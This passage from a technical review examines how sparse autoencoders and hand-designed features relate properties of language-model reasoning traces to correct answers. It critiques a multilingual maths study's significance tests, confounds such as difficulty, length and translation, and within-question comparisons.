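where $y$ is 1 if people chose the first response, $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell_\Delta$ matters because people often prefer longer responses, so anything common in long responses could otherwise seem popular. They convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, which is how much more often people choose a response with the feature when length stays the same. On the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, for example, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19.

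The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a language model trained for that task. In one dataset, annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33% matched at least one of four random inactive features.

A score can still be misread. In the same dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the responses and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues also caution that their features may not be what caused people's choices.

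They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, so their results do not cover mathematical reasoning, though the design would suit it well. A researcher could pair a correct and an incorrect trace for the same question and train the autoencoder on the difference between their embeddings. This would remove most of the influence of topic and difficulty, which could otherwise make a concept look harmful just because it is common on hard problems. Ki and colleagues already generated 32 traces per question for another experiment, and these could supply the pairs, except for questions that a model always or never gets right.

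Controlling for length would need more care with reasoning traces than with chatbot responses. When a model gets stuck repeating itself, the repetition makes the trace longer, so controlling for length could hide most of the relationship between repetition and failure. Reporting the scores both with and without the control would be safest.

### Which texts the multilingual scores describe

The separation scores, p-values and prevalences that Ki and colleagues report match columns in the table from HypotheSAEs' validation step. The reported prevalences also reach 99%, whereas an average neuron is active on only 3% of chunks. The scores were therefore probably calculated for the names rather than the neurons.

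It is less clear whether the annotated texts were new. HypotheSAEs recommends held-out texts for validation, but its scoring function accepts any set of annotations and labels, including those for the training texts. Neither Ki and colleagues' paper nor their README shows that the scores come from held-out text, so it is safest to assume that selection has exaggerated them.

The paper is also unclear about whether a score compares traces or chunks. It defines prevalence as "the fraction of examples in which it appears" but doesn't define an example. HypotheSAEs treats each text it receives as an example, and Ki and colleagues gave the autoencoder chunks, so chunks are the more likely unit. One of their AIME results also suggests this. A Bengali concept with a prevalence of 90% has a separation of −12 points and a p-value below 0.01. If the unit were traces, only 18 of the 180 would lack the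 concept, and $t$ would be about 1, far from significant. With an estimated 2,500 chunks, the t-test could easily give p < 0.01. This reasoning assumes that the published p-values come from an ordinary t-test.

If chunks are the unit, a prevalence of 90% means that 90% of chunks match the concept's name, and the share of traces with at least one matching chunk could be higher. The scores would also give long traces more weight. For the school problems, where most traces probably fit in one chunk, the choice of unit should make little difference.

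Ki and colleagues do not mention correcting for the number of tests. If they named 20 concepts for each of four models, ten languages and two problem sets, there were 1,600 concepts, and about 80 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if none were related to correctness. For each dataset and language, they picked the three significant concepts with the largest separations, which favors concepts whose separation was overestimated. Of their 13 example concepts, six have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and would fail the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for a list of 20. Two have p-values below 0.001 and would pass. The other five have p-values between 0.001 and 0.01 and could pass or fail.

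### The Telugu score

One of the two concepts that would pass applies to Telugu school problems and describes traces that translate the problem into English to clarify ambiguous terms. Ki and colleagues give it a separation of +2 points, a prevalence of 50% and a p-value below 0.001. Its separation is the smallest among their examples, but its p-value is one of the two lowest.

The t-test formula shows how many texts such a result would need. With $n$ texts, half of them with the concept, and an overall accuracy of $a$, the standard error of the separation is about $2\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. A p-value below 0.001 requires the separation to be at least 3.29 standard errors from zero, so

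$$n\;\ge\;\left(\frac{2\times 3.29}{0.02}\right)^{2}a(1-a)\;\approx\;108{,}000\;a(1-a)$$

The study has at most 750 Telugu school traces per model.

| Overall accuracy | Independent texts needed for p < 0.001 | p-value with 750 independent texts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27,000 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 17,000 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 9,700 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 5,100 | 0.21 |

Very high accuracy would not be enough either. If every trace with the concept were correct and 98% of the others were, 750 traces would give a p-value of about 0.006. Rounding does not explain the gap, because a true separation of 2.4 points would still give a p-value of about 0.003. Combining all four models would give 3,000 traces, still too few at the accuracies in the table. Reaching 10,000 texts by splitting traces into chunks would take about 13 chunks per trace, but school traces average only 19 steps, and chunks of one trace are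 not independent.

By contrast, the reported p-value for the German repetition concept is too high for its separation of −82 points and prevalence of 13%. Even with 250 texts, $t$ would be below −11 and the p-value far below 0.001. Ki and colleagues mark the p-value only as below 0.01, the level they use for results that do not reach 0.001. A t-test would give such a weak result only with fewer than about 25 texts, so no single sample size can explain both the German and the Telugu p-values.

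One possible explanation is that the p-values come from the joint regression, which HypotheSAEs lists in the same table as the t-test. In that regression, a concept with almost no separation can be highly significant, as economic growth was in the speeches. A concept with a large separation can be less significant if other concepts on the list describe nearly the same texts, and several German neurons may well respond to repetition. However, Ki and colleagues label the column as the p-value of the separation score, and the README does not show how they calculated it. The table may also contain a mistake.

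The Telugu separation is too small to distinguish from zero. With 750 independent traces and 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +8 points, and it would be wider if answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The score is therefore also consistent with no difference or a small disadvantage, although Ki and colleagues cite it as a sign that translating the problem into English goes with better results.

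## What the method found in multilingual maths traces

The Telugu score is one of 13 that Ki and colleagues published. They question the common assumption in multilingual training that a model reasons well in another language if its reasoning resembles its English reasoning. Some developers reward models for this resemblance. If the reasoning habits associated with correct answers differ between languages, such rewards could discourage good reasoning.

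### Models, languages and problems

The study covers four open-weight models: DeepSeek's Distill-Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. Some appendix tables give other sizes, so it is unclear which Qwen3 model some of the figures describe. The languages are English, German, Spanish, French, Russian, Bengali, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Chinese.

The 250 school problems come from MGSM-Rev2, a corrected version of an older set that professional translators produced. The revision changed an average of 15.8% of the questions to fix mistranslations and ambiguities. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini translated the 60 AIME problems, which date from 2024 and 2025. On an automatic measure of translation quality, the school problems average 0.851 and the AIME problems 0.810, so poor translation is somewhat more likely to cause failures on AIME.

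Accuracy differed widely between languages. The Qwen3 model solved 98.8% of the school problems in English but only 37.2% in Swahili. Its Swahili traces were also longer, averaging 41 steps compared with 26 in English.

### The published concepts

The table lists all 13 concepts, with separations in percentage points.

| Problems | Language | Concept | Separation | Prevalence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
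| School | Bengali | Questions or reinterprets the problem because it seems inconsistent | −39 | 13% | General |
| School | Bengali | Discusses possible translation errors in the problem | −28 | 79% | General |
| School | English | Questions itself and reconsiders how to read the problem | +24 | 92% | General |
| School | German | Repeats a phrase or step word for word | −82 | 13% | General |
| School | Swahili | Puts the final answer under a bold heading | +10 | 19% | General |
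| School | Telugu | Translates the problem into English to clarify ambiguous terms | +2 | 50% | General |
| School | Thai | Mixes several languages | −36 | 90% | General |
| School | Chinese | Numbers its steps "first", "second", "finally" | +31 | 54% | General |
| AIME | Bengali | Repeatedly corrects earlier steps | −12 | 90% | General |
| AIME | English | Re-evaluates earlier steps in the calculations | +14 | 99% | Task-specific |
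| AIME | German | Uses logarithmic identities to solve equations | +11 | 18% | Task-specific |
| AIME | Spanish | Often uses "Wait" when reconsidering a step | −17 | 83% | General |
| AIME | Chinese | Uses deductions and checks to verify earlier calculations | +38 | 62% | Task-specific |

These concepts are a selection from the top three by separation for each language and problem set, a pool of at most 60. Ki and colleagues printed some that overlapped least between languages, which makes the languages look more different than the full lists would. They printed none for French or Russian.

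Under the selection rule, a Telugu concept with a separation of two points made the top three on the school problems, so at most two significant Telugu concepts on those problems can have had a larger separation. Either the method found very little in Telugu or the published figure is wrong.

The table also doesn't identify which model each concept came from, although each model had its own autoencoders. The German repetition concept probably came from one of the Distill-Qwen models. If 13% of texts contain repetition and accuracy is 82 points lower on them, overall accuracy can be at most 1 − 0.13 × 0.82, or 89%. Both Qwen3 models solved 96.8% of the German school problems, while the 7-billion-parameter Distill-Qwen model solved 76.4%. If the concept came from a Qwen3 model, a few traces stuck in a loop must have produced dozens of chunks each, and the 13% would come from very few failures.

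Ki and colleagues don't explain how they separated general concepts from task-specific ones. The German concept about logarithms is clearly tied to certain problems. But they count re-evaluating earlier steps as task-specific in English and correcting earlier steps as general in Bengali. This may be because the English and Chinese names mention calculations. A better test would be to annotate the other problem set, or a task outside maths, with the same names and check whether the separations persist.

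### Sixteen features designed by hand

Ki and colleagues intended the autoencoders to complement a more conventional analysis, in which they chose 16 features themselves and measured each one on every trace.

Three features compare a question or trace with its English version. The first is the quality of the question's translation. The second, semantic similarity, compares the LaBSE embeddings of the two traces. The third, structural similarity, uses labels that GPT-4o gave to each step, such as "planning" or "calculating". An algorithm from molecular biology finds the best-matching stretch of the two label sequences, adding 2 for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch or gap. The similarity is this total divided by twice the length of the shorter sequence. Suppose the English trace goes setup, plan, calculate, calculate, answer, and the Thai one goes setup, calculate, calculate,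 answer. Four matches add 8 and one gap subtracts 1, so the total is 7. Twice the length of the Thai sequence is 8, which gives a similarity of 0.875.

Another five features concern the steps:

- The number of steps.
- Validity, the extent to which each step follows from the earlier steps it depends on. A separate classifier judges this, and a step gets zero if it contradicts any of them.
- Direct utility, the share of steps on a path of dependencies that leads to the final answer.
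- Indirect utility, the share of steps that support those steps.
- V-information, which measures how much the trace raises the model's confidence in the correct answer. For a question $q$, a trace $t$ and a correct answer $a$, it is $\log p(a \mid q,t) - \log p(a \mid q)$.

Each of the last eight features is the share of steps that GPT-4o gave a particular label. The labels are for setting up the problem, planning, recalling facts, calculating, checking earlier work, managing uncertainty, consolidating results and stating the final answer.

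For each feature, model and language, Ki and colleagues fitted a logistic regression,

$$P(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta\tilde z)$$

where $y$ is the correctness label and $\tilde z$ is the feature's value, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They report the change in predicted accuracy from one standard deviation below the mean to one above:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc}=\sigma(\alpha+\beta)-\sigma(\alpha-\beta)$$

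With $\alpha = 1.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, predicted accuracy rises 16 points, from 71% to 87%. This effect is measured over two standard deviations, while a separation score compares presence with absence, so their scales differ slightly. Two standard deviations equal the full difference between absence and presence for a concept found in half the texts, but only about two thirds of it for a concept found in 13%.

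Most features had positive effects. Accuracy tended to be higher when the question was well translated, when the trace resembled the English one, and when more of the steps contributed to the answer. Calculating and consolidating results also had positive effects, while managing uncertainty usually had a negative one. The number of steps had almost no effect. When Ki and colleagues fitted all the features together, most effects shrank. Semantic similarity and both kinds of utility stayed clearly positive, but the effects of the eight labels became more mixed.

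Part of the effect of direct utility may come from how it is calculated, which is by working backward from the step labeled as the final answer. A trace that runs out of space before reaching an answer has no such step, so its direct utility is presumably zero, and its correctness label is also zero.

### What the autoencoders confirmed and added

Ki and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders largely recovered the patterns in the hand-designed features. The clearest matches are on AIME. The Spanish "Wait" concept and the Bengali concept about repeated corrections both resemble managing uncertainty and, like it, are associated with lower accuracy. The German concept about logarithms is a kind of calculation and, like calculation in general, is associated with higher accuracy. But both analyses use the same models and questions, so their agreement does not show that the patterns would recur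 on new problems.

Other matches are looser. Ki and colleagues treat the German repetition concept as a form of uncertainty, but a model can repeat a sentence without expressing doubt. They also pair the Bengali concept about translation errors with the translation-quality feature. The annotating model marked 79% of texts as discussing translation errors, which is surprising because Bengali has the highest quality score of the nine translated versions of the school problems, at 0.874. The annotating model may have counted any text that restates or interprets the question.

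The English self-questioning concept has a separation of +24 points, although none of the hand-designed features had much effect on English school problems. The concept appears in 92% of texts, so the comparison depends on the remaining 8%. That is about 60 texts if all 750 English school traces were short enough to fit in one chunk each. A handful of failures among them could account for the whole difference.

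The regressions show that steps that help to reach the answer are associated with higher accuracy, but they don't show what such traces look like. The autoencoders mainly add this detail. The Chinese concept about numbering steps, for example, describes a feature that readers can recognize immediately. Numbering itself may not improve accuracy, however, since a model may number its steps only when it already knows how to solve the problem.

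Language mixing is also new, because none of the 16 features measures it. The traces had passed a language detector, but a detector that picks a single main language would accept a Thai text with some English in it. The 90% prevalence is harder to interpret, because the annotating model may have counted names, units and mathematical terms in Latin letters. If it did, the concept would fit almost any Thai solution, and the remaining 10% would be the unusual texts. Measuring how much of each text is in another language would then be more useful, and a program could do that without an autoencoder.

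### Where languages conflict

On the school problems, more self-checking was associated with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. Ki and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about Billy, who sells DVDs to eight customers. Three buy one each, two buy two each and three buy nothing, so he sells seven. In the English trace, the model confirms that the groups add up to eight customers, then gives the correct answer. In the Swahili trace, it keeps returning to the statement that the first three customers buy one DVD each and answers 10.

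GPT-4o can give the same label to a check that settles a question and one that reopens it, so the feature does not distinguish them. The conflict may therefore be between two kinds of checking rather than two languages. It could also come from labeling errors, since nobody verified GPT-4o's labels in Swahili or Telugu.

None of the published Swahili or Telugu concepts is about self-checking, but the AIME concepts show a similar conflict between other languages. Concepts about going back over earlier steps have separations of +14 points in English and +38 in Chinese, but −12 in Bengali and −17 in Spanish. The names again suggest different behaviours, since the English and Chinese concepts are about re-evaluating or verifying calculations, while the Bengali one is about repeated corrections, which imply repeated mistakes. The English concept also has a prevalence of 99%, so only about 25 of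 an estimated 2,500 English chunks lack it, and these could all come from a few traces.

The hand-designed features conflicted more often on AIME. Stating the final answer more often helped in English but sometimes hurt in other languages. Validity had nearly the largest possible positive effect in English but a negative effect in some other languages. The validity result may come from a flaw in the measurement. The classifier used to determine whether one step follows from another was trained on MNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs, and Ki and colleagues don't mention translating the traces before applying it. Its scores on AIME are also extremely low. For the Qwen3 models in German, average validity was about 0.02, so the classifier almost never classified a step as following from earlier ones, even though these models solved more than 60% of the problems.

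### How similar the concept names are

Ki and colleagues checked whether the autoencoders find the same concepts in different settings. They took the top ten concepts for each language and problem set and compared their names using sentence embeddings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Models in the same series, school problems | 0.82 to 0.85 |
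| Models in different series, school problems | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Languages, Distill-Qwen models, school problems | 0.13 to 0.65 |
| School problems and AIME, same model | 0.56 to 0.63 |

These figures are hard to interpret because there is no baseline for unrelated names. All the names are short English descriptions of mathematical reasoning, so "double-checks a sum" and "numbers its steps" would have some similarity despite describing different habits. A similarity of 0.51 between series would mean no agreement if unrelated names typically scored 0.5, but quite a lot if they scored 0.1. The lowest scores between languages suggest that unrelated lists can score well below 0.5, if Ki and colleagues used the same calculation throughout.

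The researchers could have measured a lower baseline for similarity by naming some neurons that were not selected and comparing those names with the top ten. They could have measured an upper baseline by retraining an autoencoder on the same traces with a different random seed and comparing the two lists. If those lists had a similarity of only 0.6, for example, no one could expect a higher similarity between problem sets.

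The similarity calculation is also unclear. Ki and colleagues describe it as an average over pairs of names, but in the tables each list has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself. An average over all pairs from a list of ten different names would be lower, because most pairs contain different names. The researchers may have filled in these values by convention, or compared each name only with its closest match in the other list.

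The order of the similarity scores is more informative than their size. Models in the same series produced more similar concepts than models in different series, perhaps because their traces look alike. On the school problems in German, Spanish and French, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Distill-Qwen model averaged five steps, while the Qwen3 models averaged 13 to 17. Among language pairs, Spanish and French had the most similar concepts, at 0.65, followed by English and German at 0.57. Swahili and Chinese had the least similar.

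Ki and colleagues point out that related languages tend to have more similar concepts. A shortage of training text could also make a language's concepts unusual. This explanation fits Swahili and Telugu but not Chinese, whose similarity to every other language is 0.25 or less even though there is plenty of Chinese text.

### Training responses scored by influence

The closest parallel to the multilingual study uses a different label. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, wanted to know which of a model's own responses are worth training on during reinforcement learning. They gave each response an influence score:

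$$\mathrm{Score}_i = g_i \cdot \bar g_{\mathrm{val}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for response $i$, which determines how training on it would change the model, and $\bar g_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average gradient for a set of solutions that people prefer. The score is positive if the two gradients would push the model in a similar direction. The method drops responses with negative scores.

To learn what distinguishes positive from negative responses, the researchers trained a Batch TopK autoencoder on embeddings of responses by Qwen 2.5 3B, with 32 neurons and a sparsity setting of five. GPT-5 named each neuron from the 15 responses that activated it most strongly. The neurons most typical of positive responses included those for line-by-line arithmetic and for setting up an equation with one unknown. Those most typical of negative responses included neurons for misapplied percentages and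 for solutions that keep ending with the answer 1.

This fits the idea that explicit, orderly steps go with better solutions, but the evidence is thin. Shu and colleagues report no separation scores or significance tests for the neurons, and no check of the neurons' names. Format may also play a part, since one positive neuron responds to solutions that end with the answer on its own line after four hash signs, the format the maths prompts required. Likewise, the Swahili concept about bold headings may reflect something other than layout, such as whether the model finished its solution.

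Influence also differs from correctness. One response reasons that there are three dogs for every two cats, so 14 cats means 21 dogs. The reasoning is correct and seems sound, but its score is slightly negative, and Shu and colleagues list it as an example of a shortcut.

### Grouping solutions by style

Jiang and colleagues' toolkit shows how to keep the topic of a problem from dominating the analysis, although they did not look for features related to correctness. The autoencoder for their reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, has 65,536 features. They represent each text as a list of numbers, one for each feature's highest activation on any token. Most of the features already have names, so a researcher can first discard those unrelated to the research question.

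One experiment grouped 1,000 solutions to grade-school maths problems using the 500 features whose names were most similar to "step by step reasoning". Solutions in one group used words such as "first" and "then", those in another used connectors such as "so" and "since", and those in a third went directly through the calculations. Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions into problems about time and distance, money, and counting objects. An embedding model explicitly instructed to group by reasoning style still grouped them by topic.

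The style groups were less distinct than most of the topic groups. Using only the group descriptions, a language model assigned 55% to 75% of solutions to the right style group, compared with 42%, 94% and 98% for the three topic groups from ordinary embeddings. Still, the result suggests that LaBSE's embeddings may also mostly reflect topic. The multilingual study would benefit from filtering for features about reasoning before computing correlations with correctness.

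The toolkit can also find repetition like that in the German concept. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE features returned one that kept repeating a French phrase. But the service that Jiang and colleagues used accepts at most 2,048 tokens, so AIME traces longer than that would have to be split.

In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the toolkit, Nick and Lily describe the features as "tags" on a text. Comparing the responses of two models took about 700,000 language-model tokens with these tags and 3.3 million without them. But when they grouped social media posts using only features about sentiment or emotion, the groups did not match the human labels. They suggest this is because every feature counts equally, however little it matters to the distinction. Grouping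 by reasoning style could have the same problem.

### Transcripts of agents learning a game

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar approach to much longer texts. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. Two training runs produced 6,400 transcripts. The main analysis covers 900 transcripts from the successful run. Each is about 50,000 tokens long and includes the agent's reasoning, messages and moves.

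Yan and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B as the reader model, with an existing autoencoder of about 262,000 features, and ran the transcripts through it in overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. They then correlated each feature's activations in the agent's own text with the training step, which they used in place of the correctness label. A language model named the most strongly correlated features, rated how interesting they were and grouped similar ones.

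To test each name, the researchers gave language models two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first or last. They asked once with the name and once without it. The name significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 grouped features (90%) and 9 of 20 single features (45%). Hypotheses that a language model had proposed after reading summaries of the transcripts significantly improved them in 3 of 14 cases (21%). The largest published gain, 53 percentage points, came from a group about the agent correcting itself mid-thought with "Wait", the same habit as in the Spanish AIME concept. One of the two excerpts always came from text that matched the hypothesis, which made the task easier than judging random text.

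People benefited less from the names. When 32 volunteers did the same kind of task, they were more accurate with the name than without it for only 7 of 12 grouped features. The change in accuracy ranged from +52 to −28 points, and each name was tested on about five pairs of excerpts. In some pairs, neither excerpt contained the behavior. Three developers of the game environment had earlier rated the grouped features as both helpful and easy to apply, so a name that experts rate highly may still not help anyone classify a text.

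Yan and colleagues also added ten of the grouped features to the instructions of an untrained model playing France. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report playing ten games with the additions and ten without, and give a p-value of 0.006. But if the published spreads are standard deviations, ten games in each condition would give a p-value of about 0.05, and 0.006 would require 20. Because they added all ten features together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

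## Whether the concepts cause correct answers

A concept can predict correctness without affecting it. Suppose a model writes 100 traces for easy problems and 100 for hard ones, and gets 90% of the easy traces and 30% of the hard ones right. It uses the word "Wait" in 20 of the easy traces and 80 of the hard ones, and within each group the word makes no difference to accuracy. Across all 200 traces, those with "Wait" are right 42% of the time and those without it 78%, because the model uses the word more often on hard problems.

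| | Traces with "Wait" | Correct | Traces without "Wait" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 80 | 72 |
| Hard | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 100 | 78 |

Accuracy is 42% with the word "Wait" and 78% without it, a separation of −36 points, but deleting every "Wait" would not correct any answers. A milder version of this pattern could produce the −17 point separation of the Spanish AIME concept about "Wait".

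Real models check their work more on harder problems. *TRACES* (2026) counts the verification steps in solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded by difficulty. Among correct solutions, the number of these steps before the model first reached the answer grew with difficulty, so failure cannot explain the increase. Pooling easy and hard problems could still make checking look harmful, because models check more on the problems they are more likely to get wrong.

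### Subject matter and translation

Subject matter can mislead in the same way. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) compared two models' accuracy when the trace contained a given word with their average accuracy. "Equation", "substitute" and "therefore" were among the words linked to the highest accuracy. The researchers call this an artefact, because one of their two question sets, Humanity's Last Exam, covers many subjects and both models did better than average on its maths questions. DeepSeek-R1 got 9% of the maths questions right and 2% of the chemistry questions.

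Accuracy also varies by topic within maths. On Omni-MATH, the other question set, DeepSeek-R1 solved 78% of the algebra problems and 58% of the discrete mathematics problems. The German concept about logarithmic identities, which has a separation of +11 points, may therefore mark a type of problem that is easier for the model.

A faulty translation can cause both doubts about the wording and a wrong answer. Suppose 10% of the questions are badly translated. On these, 80% of the traces express doubt about the wording and 30% of the answers are right. On the others, 5% of the traces express doubt and 90% of the answers are right. If the doubts themselves have no effect, accuracy is 52% among traces that express doubt and 89% among the rest. The separation is −37 points and the prevalence is 12.5%.

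Ki and colleagues report almost the same figures, −39 points and 13%, for their Bengali concept about questioning the problem. Ten percent may be too high for a set that translators have already corrected, but the corrections changed 18.4% of the Bengali questions and even 8.8% of the English ones. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors can impair the model's understanding, and therefore its reasoning, and that they could not fully separate the two.

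### Length and unfinished answers

Wrong answers tend to have longer traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the multilingual study, on all three problem sets it covers. Length alone can give a phrase a large separation. Suppose a phrase appears at random in 10% of chunks, correct traces have five chunks, and wrong ones have 15. The phrase appears at least once in 41% of the correct traces and 79% of the wrong ones. If half of all traces are correct, accuracy is 34% in traces with the phrase and 74% in those without it.

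Scoring chunks instead of traces removes this bias, since the phrase is equally common in chunks from correct and wrong traces. The bias remains for phrases that models mostly use late in a trace. If a phrase first becomes common in the tenth chunk, only the wrong traces in this example are long enough to have a tenth chunk.

Some traces never reach an answer. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence...*, ran the 7-billion-parameter Distill-Qwen model, which Ki and colleagues also used, on 200 AIME problems in English, stopping it at 10,000 tokens. It finished its reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5% of them right, compared with 11.5% of the other 87. Difficulty did not account for the gap, since on the hardest third of the problems, all 18 finished traces were right and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong.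 On the 30 problems from AIME 2025, which are newer than the model's training data, it was right on all 11 that it finished and none of the other 19.

Anything typical of unfinished traces will look harmful in such data. If a phrase occurs in 80% of the unfinished traces and 20% of the finished ones, but has no effect in either group, its separation is −50 points. Conversely, the Swahili concept for a bold final-answer heading may have a positive separation partly because traces with that heading have reached an answer. The limit in the multilingual study was more than three times as high, so a smaller share of its traces should be unfinished.

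Simply discarding unfinished traces would be a mistake, however, because it could hide a real effect. If a model starts repeating a sentence and therefore never answers, the repetition has caused the failure. But the model may instead repeat itself because it is already stuck, in which case interrupting the repetition would only produce a wrong answer sooner. The separation of −82 points for the German repetition concept is compatible with either explanation.

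### Comparing traces of the same question

Difficulty, topic and translation are the same for every trace of a given question, so comparing those traces with each other removes all three. Write $z_{qi}$ for the strength of a concept in trace $i$ of question $q$, and $y_{qi}$ for the trace's correctness label. The researcher subtracts the question's averages,

$$\tilde z_{qi}=z_{qi}-\bar z_q,\qquad \tilde y_{qi}=y_{qi}-\bar y_q$$

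and correlates $\tilde z$ with $\tilde y$ across all questions. If a model solves a question in 12 of 16 attempts, each correct trace gets a value of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Had the "Wait" example consisted of one easy and one hard question, with 100 traces each, this correlation would be exactly zero.

Questions that the model always or never solves contribute nothing. With three answers per question, as in the main analysis by Ki and colleagues, a question that the model solves 90% of the time has a 27% chance of producing both right and wrong answers. With 32 answers, the chance is 97%.

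Individual traces still differ in ways that can affect both the wording and the answer. A model may make a mistake in its third line, notice a contradiction in its tenth and write "Wait". The mistake then causes both the word and the wrong answer. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on a model's internal state and could predict eventual correctness after only a few tokens of reasoning. The classifiers may partly be picking up on question difficulty, but a trace may also already be likely to fail before a phrase like "Wait" appears.

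Researchers often generate answers at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's word choice is. A high temperature could make a trace both more rambling and less accurate, so traces should also be compared only with others generated at the same temperature.

### Adding covariates to the selection step

Researchers can also adjust for known influences, called covariates, when they select neurons. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs in this way. In one example, talk of national parks predicts a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although parks are not themselves a partisan issue.

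Their first method subtracts the average activation and the average label within each group of texts, then runs LASSO on what is left. It also gives more weight to texts from rare groups. If each question is its own group, the subtraction is the same as the within-question comparison above.

The second method is for patterns that change direction between groups. It gives LASSO the covariates and their products with the activations:

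$$\eta = Z\beta + C\delta + \sum_p (Z\odot C_p)\,\gamma_p$$

Here $Z$ is the table of activations, $C_p$ is the column for covariate $p$, and $\odot$ multiplies every neuron's activation on a text by that text's covariate value. The coefficient $\beta$ measures a neuron's general relationship with the outcome, and $\gamma_p$ measures how that relationship changes with covariate $p$. A neuron qualifies if either is large.

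Xu and colleagues tested both methods on collections of US Congress bills with known differences planted in them. When the topics of interest made up only a small part of one collection, the first method's concepts had an average similarity of 0.73 to the planted differences, compared with 0.39 for ordinary LASSO and 0.36 for the second method. But only the second method worked when the differences reversed after 2011.

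Reversals of that kind may occur in the multilingual study, where going back over earlier steps has a positive separation in English and a negative one in Bengali. Ki and colleagues could have found such differences with a single autoencoder trained on the traces from all ten languages, using language as a covariate. Each neuron would also have been trained on about ten times as much text.

Adjusted results can differ greatly between tasks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares correct and wrong traces after adjusting for the question, the model and the length of the trace. In one set of tasks, H-ARC, wrong traces contained significantly more hedging words, but repeated phrases showed no clear difference. In another, wrong traces repeated phrases significantly more, but the difference in hedging could easily have been due to chance. Self-correction did not differ significantly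 in either set. Adjustment also cannot account for influences that nobody has measured.

A simpler alternative is to compare matched pairs, each with one right and one wrong trace of the same question. Both traces should come from the same model. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) instead compares 105 pairs in which Llama3-8B gave a wrong answer and Qwen3-14B a right one under the same conditions. The wrong traces differed significantly from the right ones in length, in how often the model verified or backtracked, and in how early it settled on an answer. These differences may reflect failed reasoning, or just how Llama and Qwen write.

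### Length, reviewing and abandoned attempts

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, carried out the largest within-question comparison discussed here. (The Feng who led the work on LaBSE is a different researcher.) They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, for 300 maths problems and 198 science questions, and measured three properties of each trace:

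- Length in characters.
- Review ratio, the share of the text that checks, restates or undoes earlier work. Llama 4 Maverick labeled the text, and people agreed with 90% of its labels.
- Failed-step fraction, the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew each trace as a graph and marked these steps. If six of 20 steps belong to an approach that the model gave up, the fraction is 0.3.

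For the same question, shorter traces and traces with less reviewing were more often correct for most models, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for reviewing in maths. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models in both subjects. The relationships in maths were clearest on harder problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more reviewing. Stylistic features had no consistent relationship with accuracy across models. Feng and colleagues sampled most models at four temperatures, so temperature could explain part of these differences.

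The study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues pools one answer to each of thousands of questions, so question difficulty can affect all its results. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points for every additional 1,000 words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell by 3. On Humanity's Last Exam, where both models got about 9% right, length made no visible difference to accuracy.

The words most closely associated with errors included "guess", "stuck" and "hard". On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's traces containing "guess" were 42% as accurate as its average trace. The models hedged in about 10% of their sentences on Omni-MATH and 20% on the harder exam, which suggests that difficulty produces hedging. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the words could simply be more common on harder problems.

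Length may also matter only on some questions, and not always in the same direction. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied three Qwen3 models and found that length made little difference on questions that a model nearly always or hardly ever solved. On questions it solved 25% to 75% of the time, answers near the average length of correct answers were most often right, and accuracy was lower for both shorter and longer ones. The method may exaggerate this peak because it measures each answer's distance from the average length of the correct answers alone. When there are only a few correct answers, their lengths lie close to that average because it is calculated from them.

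In the multilingual study by Ki and colleagues, the number of steps has almost no effect in the regressions, but always picking the longest of 32 traces clearly lowers accuracy. Both results could be explained if accuracy peaks at a moderate length. The regressions compare moderately long traces with moderately short ones, whereas the longest of 32 is extreme and may well be stuck in a loop.

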